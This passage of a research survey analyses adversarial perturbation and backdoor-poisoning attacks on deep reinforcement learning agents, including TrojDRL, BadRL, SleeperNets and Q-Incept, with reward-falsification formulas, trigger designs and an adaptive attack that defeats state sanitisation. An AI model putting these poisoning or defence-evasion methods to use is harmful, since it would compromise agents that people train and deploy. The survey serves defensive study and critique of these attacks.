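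The victims were three public agents from OpenAI, each trained on 200 million frames, and five that the researchers trained on 80 million. Without an attack, these agents hit the centre about 100 times in 40,000 frames, as a by-product of winning. With the ATN, they did as well on average as DQNs trained from scratch to hit the centre.

The victim's four-image input holds 28,224 values between 0 and 1. In the main experiment, the Euclidean length of the disturbance could not exceed 2.82. Within that limit, the ATN could change every pixel by about 4 out of 255 grey levels, or turn seven pixels from black to white. Tretschk and colleagues describe the disturbances as visible but unlikely to bother a human player. Only the size limit keeps them inconspicuous, since there is no discriminator.

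As a baseline, they adapted Behzadan and Munir's policy induction attack, which uses a separate DQN to choose the move and FGSM to try to induce it. FGSM induced the chosen move in 86% to 95% of attempts on their own agents, and the baseline scored about as many centre hits there as the ATN. On OpenAI's agents, FGSM succeeded in only 49% to 61% of attempts, and the ATN did clearly better. One likely reason is that the ATN learns which moves it can induce, while the separate DQN plans as if every attempt will succeed.

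Each image stays in the victim's input for four decisions, and the ATN can also alter it differently each time. A poisoner might not be able to do this. An attacker who controls only the camera can't change an earlier image. If a replay buffer stored the altered inputs, a defender could compare copies of the same image and find that they differ.

### advRL-GAN: learning from the victim's responses

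*Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu and Sun, 2022) added a discriminator and removed the need for the victim's parameters. In its attack, advRL-GAN, the attacker is a reinforcement learning agent. An encoder compresses the true screen into a code, the attacker adds a learned disturbance to the code, and a generator turns the result into a false screen. The victim acts on this screen, and the attacker receives the negative of the victim's reward. Over many episodes, the attacker raises the probability of disturbances that were followed by low scores.

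The GAN is a Wasserstein GAN, in which the discriminator gives each image a score instead of a probability. The generator and encoder minimise

$$L_G = -\mathbb{E}[D(\tilde{s})] + 10\,L_{\text{adv}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{latent}} + 10\,L_{\text{norm}},$$

where $\tilde{s}$ is the false screen. The first term rewards screens that the discriminator accepts, and the other three are the regularisation losses:

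- $L_{\text{adv}}$ pushes the victim towards the action it considers worst in the true state. Making the best action less likely would not be enough, because the victim might switch to one that is nearly as good.
- $L_{\text{latent}}$ is the KL divergence between the disturbed codes and a standard normal distribution. It is meant to keep the codes in a region that the generator turns into believable screens.
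- $L_{\text{norm}}$ is the sum of the absolute pixel differences between the true and false screens.

Yu and Sun's attack is only partly black-box. It doesn't require the victim's parameters, but it does require knowing which action the victim ranks last on every clean screen, which an observer can't learn by watching the victim play. Their printed formula for $L_{\text{adv}}$ also takes the logarithm of the attacker's output instead of the victim's, so it is unclear how this loss could influence the victim's actions without access to the victim's gradients.

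Yu and Sun use "natural" to mean that the false screen looks like something the game could show, with changes that follow the content of the image. They give the example of an earlier GAN attack on handwritten digits, which made a classifier read a 3 as a 2 by thickening one stroke and thinning another, while FGSM scattered noise over the background. In their own images, advRL-GAN mostly altered the ball and paddle in Breakout, and in Pong the paddle that was about to hit the ball. Their evidence that the screens look natural is these images and small pixel differences. They neither asked people to judge the screens nor ran a detector on them.

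The victim agents had learned six Atari games with A3C, a policy-gradient method that runs many copies of the agent in parallel. The table gives average scores over ten trials for the three games in the main text. The other black-box attacks used disturbances designed on a substitute agent.

| Game | No attack | advRL-GAN | Best other black-box attack | Best white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
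| Breakout | 345.83 | 38.23 | 44.40 | 3.50 |
| Pong | 20.62 | −12.07 | 19.50 | −21.00 |
| Chopper Command | 3,260 | 1,766.7 | 1,890 | 250 |

(Yu and Sun also list a white-box score of −22 for Pong, which must be an error because the lowest possible score is −21.)

Unequal access to the victim partly explains the large difference in Pong. advRL-GAN trained on the victim for 800,000 steps, while the competing black-box attacks never used the victim to design their disturbances. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer comparison, because every black-box attack had to work through a substitute. On Breakout, advRL-GAN still reduced scores from 356–427 to 41–48, and only the paper's own attack did better.

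Yu and Sun also removed one component at a time, a test missing from the federated GAN attack. Without the discriminator, the attack did more damage in three of the six games, including Pong, but the disturbances grew larger in all six. The discriminator therefore makes the attack stealthier, at least as measured by pixel differences, but sometimes less damaging. Removing any one of the three losses left the Pong agent with a score above 20, almost as if there were no attack. The result for $L_{\text{adv}}$ means that the game's rewards alone were not enough to guide the attacker in Pong. The result for $L_{\text{norm}}$ is surprising, because removing a limit on the disturbance should make the attack stronger, and it suggests that training was fragile.

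### PGN and the action consistency ratio

Training an attacker through full episodes is resource-intensive. *PGN* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by training a perturbation generation network on recorded play from DQN agents whose parameters are known. The loss is the sum of three terms: the distance between the original and perturbed screens, a penalty for perturbations above a fixed size, and a measure of the effect on the victim's action values. Li and colleagues say GANs inspired the design, but it has no discriminator.

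The untargeted version tries to change the value of the victim's preferred action without favouring any particular alternative. The targeted version promotes the action with the lowest value by setting its desired value to ten times the highest one, leaving the others alone and rescaling the result. For example, values of 2, 1 and 0 become 2, 1 and 20 before rescaling. This works only while the highest value is positive. If the values are −1, −2 and −3, the desired value for the last action is −10, which is even lower than before. A trained Pong agent usually predicts that it will win, so the problem may rarely arise, but an agent early in training loses most of its points and would often have negative values.

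Li and colleagues argue that an observer usually can't see an agent's inputs and can only judge its actions. They therefore measure stealth by the action consistency ratio, which is the share of steps at which the victim chooses the same action on the true and disturbed screens:

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{N_{\text{same}}}{N_{\text{total}}}.$$

The next table compares the autoencoder versions of PGN with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats FGSM in small steps. Each cell gives the average score over ten episodes, followed by the action consistency ratio.

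| Game | No attack | PGD | Targeted PGN | Untargeted PGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 / 6.6% | −21 / 8.8% | −21 / 3.9% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,155 | 222 / 0% | 210 / 0% | 2,144 / 98.6% |
| Space Invaders | 719 | 179 / 0% | 285 / 32.6% | 499.5 / 96.7% |
| Q*bert | 5,460 | 35 / 0% | 125 / 11.9% | 4,390 / 97.7% |

Targeted PGN did about as much damage as PGD in two games and slightly less in the other two, and it was about a thousand times faster than the slowest method compared. But its stealth was poor. In Pong, the victim changed its action at 91% of the steps, while a player choosing at random among the six available actions would differ from the clean policy at about 83%.

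Li and colleagues dismiss the untargeted version as too weak in most games. However, its result on Space Invaders is arguably more interesting, because the score fell by 31% although only 3.3% of the actions changed. An observer would find so few changes much harder to notice. Li and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between episodes, so part of the drop may be chance.

The ratio can also err in the other direction. Several controller inputs can have the same effect in a game, so two actions may count as different when an observer would see no difference. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the disturbed screens look genuine, which matters if a defender inspects a replay buffer.

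### Connecting one disturbance to the next

advRL-GAN and PGN compute each disturbance from the current screen, without a record of the earlier ones. He and colleagues argue that this makes the disturbances poorly coordinated. Their Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer (AAT), published in February 2026, also takes past states, actions and disturbances as input. It uses attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh earlier items in a sequence, over windows of 5, 10 and 20 steps. The short window helps to change the next action, and the longer ones help to keep the disturbances working towards the same result.

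AAT learns from recorded attacks. For each one, it estimates the advantage $A$, meaning how much more damage a disturbance did than would be expected in that situation, and then limits extreme estimates:

$$\tilde{A} = \frac{A}{1 + \lambda |A|}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, an advantage of 1 becomes 0.5 and one of 100 becomes 0.99, so an extreme overestimate for an unfamiliar state can't dominate. During an attack, a separate network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and AAT generates a disturbance to match it.

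In the black-box Breakout test, AAT reduced the victims' scores to between 20 and 28, about half their scores under advRL-GAN. The evidence that correlation over time caused the improvement is less direct. He and colleagues found that three windows worked better than one, and that their attention mechanism worked better than the standard kind. These results show that a longer memory helps, but every version tested had some memory, and no test isolated the effect of correlated disturbances. AAT also needs examples of effective attacks. With 20,000 recorded episodes in which FGSM had cut the reward by more than 80%, it reduced a DQN's score on Seaquest from 2,385 to 360. With the same number of mostly ineffective attacks, the score fell only to 2,326.

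Correlated disturbances don't necessarily produce a believable sequence of screens. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) address this more directly in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*. Their attack, SHIFT, replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, which creates an image by removing noise in steps. They call a false state history-aligned if it could have followed the states the victim has already seen. One version of SHIFT stays close to the real scene and might, for example, erase a pedestrian from a crosswalk. The other invents a whole trajectory, such as one in which the car has already passed the crosswalk. Across several environments, SHIFT reduced rewards by more than half, even against existing defences.

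*Illusory Attacks* (2022) sets a stricter standard, aiming for disturbances that are undetectable in the information-theoretic sense. According to Sun, Liu and colleagues, the false trajectory has to follow the same distribution as a normal one, and the method doesn't scale to images. Either standard would suit a poisoner who needs consecutive records to fit together. But a learning agent, unlike a trained one, still uses its rewards. If the car hits the erased pedestrian, the record will show a penalty on an apparently empty road, and a defender could notice the contradiction. To avoid this, the attacker would have to falsify the reward as well.

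### When the victim is still learning

All these generators depend on the victim staying the same. Tretschk and colleagues list this among their assumptions and say that the attacker has to retrain the ATN after any update to the victim. They consider this acceptable because deployed agents don't change continually. Retraining would be too slow against an agent that is still learning. The ATN's random exploration alone took 40 million frames to wind down, while a Pong agent reaches its best score after about 50 million, so the agent would have changed long before the attacker finished an ATN for any one version of it. AAT's recorded attacks would become outdated in the same way.

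Nobody appears to have measured how quickly such a generator loses its effect as the victim learns. One hint is that the FGSM baseline was much less reliable against OpenAI's agents than against the others. Tretschk and colleagues suspect that the longer training and different exploration schedule made those agents more robust.

A victim that is still learning can also adapt to the disturbance. For example, an agent might have to press the left button when it sees a left arrow and the right button when it sees a right arrow, while the attacker always swaps the two pictures. A trained agent gets every choice wrong. An agent that is still learning soon learns to press the button opposite to the arrow it sees, and it then gets every choice correct. But when the swapping stops, it gets every choice wrong on the genuine pictures. If the attacker instead swaps the pictures at random half the time,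 they carry no information about which button is correct, and the agent cannot learn to do better than guessing.

The example shows that an agent can score well under attack even when its policy is damaged, so a poisoning experiment has to include a test on clean observations. *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) includes this test, which was missing from their better-known experiment on Pong. They attacked DQN agents that had nearly finished learning Breakout and Pong, using FGSM to perturb each observation with a fixed probability.

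At probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, the agents' scores fell and then recovered. On clean screens, the recovered agents played almost as well as agents that had never been attacked. At 0.8 and 1.0, the agents did not recover during the experiment and also played badly on clean screens. This is good evidence that disturbed observations can do lasting damage to a policy, and that agents can recover from a milder version of the same attack.

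Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovery starts when the replay buffer contains enough disturbed transitions for the agent to learn from them. This explanation is incomplete, because the buffer fills with them even faster at a probability of 0.8. The number of clean observations that remain may matter just as much. The attacker also recomputed its disturbances from the agent's current weights, so they kept changing as the agent learned, unlike the swapped arrows. The experiments covered only two games, and they don't show at what probability agents stop recovering because none used a probability between 0.4 and 0.8.

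Training under attack can even make an agent more robust to later attacks. When Behzadan and Munir disturbed every observation of the finished agents, those that had trained under attack scored higher than those that had not. In their work on noise in the network's weights, however, ordinary DQNs steadily got worse under a training-time attack in all three games tested. Agents with noisy weights did much better, and on Assault the attack hardly affected them.

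Designers use the same effect deliberately in adversarial training. In the procedure from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017), a trained agent acts on disturbed observations, receives the real consequences, and updates its network as usual. An outside attacker who disturbed the sensors during training would start almost the same process, except that a designer controls the strength of the disturbances and can stop when they do more harm than good.

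*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains the attacker as well as the agent. The designer alternates between freezing the agent while training a network to disturb it and freezing that network while training the agent. The resulting agents withstood several strong test-time attacks. Alternating also keeps the victim from changing while the attacking network trains, which an outside attacker cannot do because they cannot pause the victim's training.

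The robustness gained from adversarial training is partly specific to the attack used in training. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) compared agents trained against two different kinds of learned attacker, and each had the advantage against the kind it had trained against. He et al. found a similar gap on Pong. An adversarially trained DQN scored 17.88 without an attack and 16.08 under FGSM, but −3.56 under advRL-GAN and −10.21 under AAT. Adversarial training therefore doesn't make an agent safe from generators in general, although agents trained against these particular generators might do better.

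If a poisoner uses a generator designed for test-time attacks during training, the victim may learn to resist it. advRL-GAN's reward is the victim's loss while the disturbance is present, so it does not favor disturbances that cause lasting damage. A poisoning generator would need a reward based on how badly the victim later plays on clean observations.

### Generators as test tools

A designer can also use a generator to find weaknesses before an attacker does. In one study of energy use in buildings, researchers tested how robust a reinforcement learning agent was to uncertainty, using new data that a GAN generated from past data. Such a test requires realistic variety more than deliberate harm, so an ordinary GAN objective suits it better than it suits poisoning. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, researchers trained a generative model on the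 states of an environment, then searched its codes for situations of special interest, such as those where a very low reward is possible. If the agent handles one badly, the designer can add similar cases to its training. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, describes adversarial training as an effective defence for agents that control power grids.

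## Backdoors and learned triggers

An attacker who plants a backdoor has to reach the agent both during training, to teach it to respond to the trigger, and after deployment, to show it the trigger. Until the trigger appears, the agent has to perform as well as a normal one, because its owner would otherwise retrain it or never deploy it.

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, express both aims in terms of $J(\pi, E)$, the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $E$. If $\pi$ is a normally trained policy, $\tilde\pi$ the backdoored one and $\tilde E$ the environment with the trigger present, the attacker wants

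$$|J(\pi,E) - J(\tilde\pi,E)| < \epsilon_1 \quad \text{with} \quad J(\pi,\tilde E) - J(\tilde\pi,\tilde E) \text{ as large as possible.}$$

The aims conflict because the same network has to serve both, and each poisoned step can distort what it learns about the real task. Kiourti and colleagues add the condition that the trigger should hardly affect a normal agent. Without this condition, a patch covering half the screen would count as a backdoor, even though it would disturb any agent.

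### TrojDRL: a grey square

The trigger is a grey 3-by-3-pixel square in the top left corner of an Atari screen, which is supposed to be irrelevant to the game. The victim learns with a policy-gradient method similar to A3C. At each poisoned step, a strong attacker stamps the square on the screen and replaces the agent's action, alternating between the target action and some other action. The attacker then sets the reward to +1 for the target action and −1 for any other.

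The attack on Breakout failed without the −1 reward for other actions. Leaving later rewards aside, suppose that every screen with the square earns +1. The agent's critic learns that such screens are worth 1, so the advantage of the target action is 1 − 1 = 0 and training does not make the agent more likely to choose it. If half of these screens instead earn −1 for other actions, their average value is 0 and the target action has an advantage of +1.

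A weak attacker controls the simulator but not the training program, so it can't replace actions. It stamps the square, then sets the reward to +1 or −1 depending on the agent's action. Kiourti and colleagues also tried an untargeted attack, which pairs the square with random actions and always gives +1. The agent then learns that any action is good when the square is present, and acts almost at random.

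For the targeted attack, poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough in all five games. The agents chose the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the square was present. The untargeted attack needed 80,000 to 320,000 poisoned states. On Breakout, 20,000 poisoned states worked if the attacker spread them evenly over training but failed if they all came at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. Forgetting could explain the failures at the beginning and in the middle, but not the one at the end. With a million poisoned states, the agent didn't learn the game at all.

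Kiourti and colleagues also counted how many consecutive screens had to show the square before the agent lost a life. In Breakout, the average was 24 under the strong targeted attack, compared with 822 for a normal agent. This is close to the roughly 20 screens that pass between two hits of the ball. In Crazy Climber, the averages were 423 and 664, with standard deviations of around 480, so the backdoor did not clearly make the agent fail sooner. However, the triggered agent gained no points in that time, while a normal agent gained 13,870.

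### Choosing the moment and the pattern

TrojDRL stamps the same square at regular intervals, whether or not a mistake at that moment would matter. Cui, Han and colleagues (2024), in *BadRL*, select the moments by their attack value, which is the loss from taking the target action $a^\dagger$ instead of the best one:

$$V_A(s) = Q^*(s, \pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s, a^\dagger).$$

If the best action is worth 10, the attack value is 0.2 when the target action is worth 9.8 and 8 when it is worth 2. The attacker keeps a list of the attack values seen so far and poisons a state only if its attack value ranks near the top. After deployment, the attacker uses the same rule to decide when to show the trigger.

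The attacker needs unlimited practice in a simulator of the clean environment to estimate $Q^*$. Cui and colleagues call the attack black-box because the attacker does not know the victim's algorithm. But Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) point out in *SleeperNets* that a company that trains an agent on its own private simulator would be safe from it.

BadRL also replaces the grey square with an optimised pattern. The attacker adjusts the pattern to raise the mutual information between the gradients that clean and triggered states produce in a policy network. Mutual information measures how much knowing one gradient reduces uncertainty about the other. If the two are closely related, ordinary training on clean states should reinforce the backdoor instead of erasing it. Cui and colleagues describe the pattern as specific to each state, but their printed algorithm takes a single pattern as input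 and adds it to every selected state. The pattern seems to be fitted to the selected states as a group more than to each one.

They compared BadRL and TrojDRL with 0.003% of training steps poisoned in Pong and Breakout, and 0.002% in the other two games. Each cell gives BadRL's result first.

| Game | Target action chosen when triggered | Performance lost when triggered | Performance kept without trigger |
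|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% / 99.4% | 100% / 87.8% | 100% / 98.7% |
| Breakout | 100% / 26.8% | 84.9% / 3.1% | 100% / 94.9% |
| Q*bert | 100% / 35.3% | 75.9% / 5.4% | 93.9% / 78.0% |
| Space Invaders | 100% / 15.9% | 76.1% / 32.6% | 99.2% / 95.5% |

TrojDRL does badly here partly because it has between an eighth and a twelfth of the poison that Kiourti and colleagues used. The comparison shows that BadRL needs less poison, not that TrojDRL is ineffective. BadRL also needs to show the trigger only rarely after deployment. In Breakout, showing it on 0.47% of screens removed most of the agent's score.

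### Rewards computed from the episode

Both attacks use fixed false rewards, and Rathbun and colleagues prove that no fixed reward works in every environment. For example, an agent in the start state might choose between an action that earns +1 at every later step and the target action, which ends the episode with no reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, the first action is worth 99. If the triggered start state gives false rewards of +1 for the target action and −1 for the other, the target action is worth 1 and the other is worth 98, so the agent ignores the trigger. The false reward would have to exceed 49.5 for the agent to choose the target action, or 499.5 at a discount factor of 0.999.

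A large fixed reward for triggered states causes a different problem. The agent may take a longer route to reach more of them, which spoils its normal performance.

SleeperNets avoids both problems by cancelling the future. For a triggered state followed by state $s'$, its theoretical reward is

$$R' = \mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s'),$$

where $a^+$ is the target action, $\mathbb{1}[a = a^+]$ is 1 if the agent takes it and 0 otherwise, and $V(s')$ is the value of what follows. When the agent adds the discounted future value $\gamma V(s')$ to this reward, the two terms cancel. In the example, the good action earns 0 − 99 now and 99 later, for a total of 0, while the target action earns 1. The target action therefore always wins, however harmful it is. The attacker also corrects the reward of the preceding step, so that reaching a triggered state is worth no more or less than reaching the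 clean version of it.

The attacker can't know $V(s')$ when the agent acts, so in SleeperNets the attacker waits until the episode ends, estimates the value from the rewards that followed, and alters the record before the agent trains on it. Rathbun and colleagues call this an outer-loop attack. It requires control over the victim's training process, but it doesn't change the agent's actions.

SleeperNets induced the target action 100% of the time in PPO agents across six environments, including a driving task, a robot car and bitcoin trading. The agents kept at least 96.5% of their normal return. TrojDRL's success rate ranged from 57.2% to 99.8%, and BadRL's from 0.2% to 99.3%. However, these were weaker versions of the earlier attacks, since TrojDRL could not change actions and BadRL had a hand-made trigger. The results are good evidence for computing the rewards from the episode, but they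 don't show how SleeperNets compares with the full BadRL attack.

The attacker can also stop poisoning whenever the backdoor works perfectly and resume if it weakens. This reduced the share of poisoned steps to 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in bitcoin trading.

### Keeping the rewards within limits

Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that the false rewards in SleeperNets can grow without limit, and a reward of −99 is easy to notice in a game whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. In their follow-up paper, *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024), TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards from −5 to +6 in Q*bert, where the normal range is 0 to 1. A defender can detect these by checking whether each reward falls within the normal range, or neutralise them by clipping rewards after the attacker has altered them.

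The researchers then looked for an attack that respects the limits. In the earlier example, if rewards must stay between 0 and 1, an attacker who changes only the rewards can make the target action worth at most 1, while the other action is still worth 99. Forcing the agent to take the target action more often doesn't help, because the agent then learns from experience how bad that action is.

Adversarial inception changes the recorded action instead. After the agent takes the good action and does well, the attacker adds the trigger to the stored state and replaces the recorded action with the target action. With the extra reward of 1, the target action appears to be worth 1 + 99 = 100. The agent learns that the target action leads to success when the trigger is present, although it has never taken that action in those conditions.

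In Q-Incept, their practical attack, the attacker looks for steps where the agent did something worthwhile. The attacker trains its own DQN on the victim's experience and scores each step by how far the estimated value of the action lies above or below the average. Steps far from the average in either direction are more likely to be poisoned. If the score is positive, the attacker relabels the action as the target action and gives it the highest reward observed so far. If the score is negative and the agent took an action other than the target, the attacker keeps the action and gives it the lowest reward.

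The next table shows how often each attack induced the target action when all three had to stay within the reward limits, averaged over five PPO training runs.

| Environment | Steps poisoned | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Robot car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
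| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Network defence | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway merging | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Breakout is the easiest environment to attack, probably because the target action was to do nothing, which often has no consequences there. Highway merging is the hardest. All its rewards are positive, so the attacker can't punish other actions, and the target action tends to cause a crash that ends the episode. In the network defence task, the success rate fell below 5% when the attacker did not relabel actions, which is strong evidence that the attack depends on relabelling.

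Q-Incept is less reliable at smaller poisoning budgets. In Pacman, its success rate fell to 60.1% at a budget of 0.1%, with a standard deviation of 46.1 percentage points, so some runs must have failed almost completely. Its Pacman agents also scored lower without the trigger than those poisoned by the other two attacks.

The relabelled records also have a weakness, because the recorded action may not match the next state. If a car drove straight ahead but its action is recorded as a right turn, the next state still shows it further along the same road. A reward check would miss this mismatch, but a defender with a good model of the dynamics could detect it. Rathbun and colleagues did not test a dynamics check. It would probably work poorly in Breakout, where one step of doing nothing looks much like one step of moving, and better in tasks where each action has a visible effect.

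### Adjusting the reward during training

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDOOR*, tested TrojDRL with different fixed rewards on 38 backdoor tasks in six environments and found that no single value worked for all of them. A larger backdoor reward generally makes the trigger more effective but worsens normal performance. Their attack therefore monitors both during training and adjusts the reward cautiously, since frequent changes could destabilise learning.

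UNIDOOR does not attack the agent at first, because the backdoor is usually easier to learn than the real task and could dominate early training. For the same reason, *TooBadRL* (2025) uses a statistical test to introduce the trigger only once the agent's normal policy has stabilised.

With continuous actions, the agent may never try the attacker's target action. If the target is a steering angle of exactly 0.7, an agent that samples angles between −1 and 1 will almost never choose it and so will almost never receive the reward for it. Ma, Zhou and colleagues solve this problem by overwriting the action in the replay buffer. They tested their attack, UNIDOOR, on 11 tasks with 53 backdoor designs and three learning algorithms, and report that it outperformed earlier attacks.

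All the attacks described so far are action-level backdoors, in which each trigger produces one action. In a policy-level backdoor, the trigger switches the agent to a different policy, such as driving to a hospital instead of a school. Ma, Zhou and colleagues prefer the action-level kind because the attacker can steer the agent towards a new goal by repeating triggers, without retraining it. But the attacker has to keep inserting triggers into the agent's observations at the right moments, whereas a policy-level backdoor may need only one.

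### Triggers that belong to the environment

A grey square in the corner never occurs in a normal game, so a defender can look for it as an anomaly. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) instead uses in-distribution triggers, which are patterns that the environment can produce by itself.

Their main example is a grid world in which the agent has to cross a river of lava through a gap. An extra line of three lava squares appears somewhere on the grid. The trigger is present when this line forms a T or a cross with the river, and the agent then earns a reward only for stepping into one of the pattern's lava squares. After training for 40 million frames, the agent reached its goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger and walked into the lava in 94 of 100 episodes with it.

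The attacker in this experiment controlled the training environment, and the agent encountered the trigger far more often than in TrojDRL. In Atari boxing, two of the ten parallel training environments contained a simpler trigger. The results therefore show that an agent can learn such a trigger, but not that an attacker could plant one with little poisoning.

A natural trigger also makes the two aims of a backdoor harder to achieve together, because it can appear without the attacker. The agent then misbehaves during ordinary use, which lowers its return and may reveal the backdoor. The proofs for BadRL and SleeperNets assume that triggered states never occur naturally, which rules out this conflict. A good in-distribution trigger has to be very rare but easy for the attacker to arrange.

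Ashcraft and Karra's second example does not meet this requirement. In it, several agents hunt a target together and have to surround it. Ashcraft and Karra retrained a finished agent for about 1.2 million frames to stop one step short of surrounding the target. Every successful hunt passes through that position, so the agent would fail at its normal task almost every time. The experiment is still relevant to people who use agents trained by others, because Ashcraft and Karra changed a finished agent without access to its original training. *PNAct* (2025) describes a similar risk, in which a user outsources training or downloads a finished policy that already contains a backdoor.

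### Gradient alignment

*Execute Order 66* adapts gradient alignment, a method for poisoning classifiers, to PPO. The attack changes only the screens used for training, so that ordinary learning on them also teaches the agent the unwanted behaviour.

Every training batch produces a gradient $g_{\text{train}}$, and the agent moves its weights in the opposite direction to reduce its training loss. The attacker has a separate loss, which is low when the agent chooses the wrong action in the target state, and its gradient is $g_{\text{adv}}$. The attacker adjusts the screens to minimise

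$$L_{\text{align}} = 1 - \frac{g_{\text{train}} \cdot g_{\text{adv}}}{\lVert g_{\text{train}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{adv}}\rVert}.$$

The alignment loss is 0 when both gradients point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. Suppose a network has two weights, the clean batch gives a gradient of (1, 0), and the attacker's gradient is (0, 1). Training on the clean batch changes only the first weight, so it doesn't help the attacker. If small changes to the screens turn the training gradient into (1, 1), the alignment loss falls from 1 to about 0.29. A step with a learning rate of 0.1 now also lowers the second weight by 0.1, which reduces the attacker's loss by about 0.1.

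In one version of the attack, the target is a state that the agent doesn't meet in training, so the attacker doesn't have to add anything to the screen later. In the target state used in Seaquest, normal agents usually moved up and right while firing. The attack altered 25% of the training data, changing each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. Agents trained on this data chose the attacker's action in the target state with a probability of 65.6% to 92.5%, depending on the action. But in three of the four cases, their average score in normal play dropped from 1,696 to between 842 and 948; the exception was an action very similar to the normal one.

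The second version uses a watermark of vertical lines over a quarter of the screen. On Breakout, altering 5% of the data was enough to make agents choose the target action with over 97% probability when the watermark was present, with minor losses when it was absent.

These shares are hundreds or thousands of times larger than in TrojDRL, so although each change is inconspicuous, there are many of them. The attacker also needs the agent's current parameters and must compute new changes as the policy develops, because PPO discards old data. When the attacker used a different agent's gradients, the attack on Breakout failed even with all the training data altered. Gradient alignment is therefore a white-box method for now, at least in reinforcement learning.

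### Removing or detecting the trigger

Kiourti and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, a defence for classifiers that searches for a small pattern pushing the model towards one output. It found a pattern close to the grey square in the Breakout agent with the targeted backdoor, but not in the agent with the untargeted one, which doesn't push the agent towards any single output. Cui and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse also failed to locate BadRL's trigger.

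State sanitisation, which Bharti and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses singular value decomposition to learn the main ways clean screens vary, then removes everything else from each new screen before the agent sees it. It doesn't try to find the backdoor. Rathbun and colleagues tested it against Q-Incept on Q*bert. At its best setting, the defence reduced the trigger's success rate to 18% while the agent's return stayed high.

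The defence left part of the trigger in place, and an attacker can exploit it. Rathbun and colleagues ran the sanitiser on the trigger and trained the agent to respond to the pattern that remained. After deployment, the attacker shows the original trigger, and the sanitiser turns it into the pattern the agent was trained on. No setting of the sanitiser then kept both the agent's return high and the attack's success rate low. The 18% figure therefore applies only to an attacker who doesn't expect the defence.

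Sanitisation also has little to remove if the trigger is a normal part of the environment. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) confirms that an in-distribution trigger can evade sanitisation, but finds that the agent's neuron activity still reveals when the trigger is present. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a defence that works while the agent is in use, also considers triggers made up of a sequence of actions over several steps, which a filter that examines one screen at a time would miss.

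### Networks that generate triggers

Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained a network to produce triggers for image classifiers. Their backdoor generating network resembles a GAN, but the victim takes the place of the discriminator. In each round of training, the attacker:

1. measures the victim's ordinary loss on clean images
2. feeds random noise to the generator to produce a batch of triggers
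3. places the triggers at random positions on clean images
4. measures the backdoor loss, which is low when the victim assigns these images to the target class
5. updates the victim to reduce both losses, and the generator to reduce only the backdoor loss

Both networks are trained to reduce the backdoor loss, whereas the networks in a GAN have opposing objectives. No part of the objective makes the triggers look natural. A conditional version also takes the target class as an input, so the attacker can generate a trigger for any class.

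On three image data sets, the triggers worked almost every time, and the classifiers lost little or no accuracy on clean images. But triggers made of pure random noise worked just as well. The generator's benefit is its flexibility. Salem and colleagues suggest adding a known defence to the training as a discriminator, so the generator learns to evade it. They also report that their varied triggers got past several defences designed for fixed ones. On handwritten digits, though, the generator produced nearly identical triggers until the team added more randomness to the network.

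*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) generates a separate trigger from each image. Training also includes images that carry triggers made for other images but keep their correct labels. The victim model thus learns to respond to a trigger only on the image it was made for, so a defender who extracts one trigger can't reuse it on other images.

No published attack appears to use such a generator against a reinforcement learner. BadRL comes closest, but it optimises a trigger pattern directly instead of training a network to produce one. Training a trigger generator looks easier in one respect than generating poisoned transitions with a GAN like pGAN. The attacker only has to measure whether the agent chooses the target action when the trigger is present, which takes one pass through the policy network, and doesn't have to work out how a changed policy will perform over whole episodes.

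The main obstacle, as with other generators, is that the agent's policy changes during training. Cui and colleagues tried a version of BadRL that adjusted the trigger to make the current policy choose the target action, much as Salem and colleagues train their generator. It worked at least 89% of the time in three games but only 0.43% of the time in Breakout, and it reduced normal performance in all four. Cui and colleagues blame the assumption that the policy stays fixed. Training the generator alongside the agent could avoid this problem, but the attacker would need the agent's gradients throughout training.

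A trigger generator also replaces only the grey square. A reinforcement learner has no labels to falsify, so the attacker still has to make the target action look rewarding by falsifying rewards or relabelling actions. Q-Incept could do this, since it works with any trigger. The attacker would have to keep running the generator after deployment and insert its output into the agent's observations, whereas a fixed trigger can be a sticker on a road sign.

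## Poisoned data sets and poisoned world models

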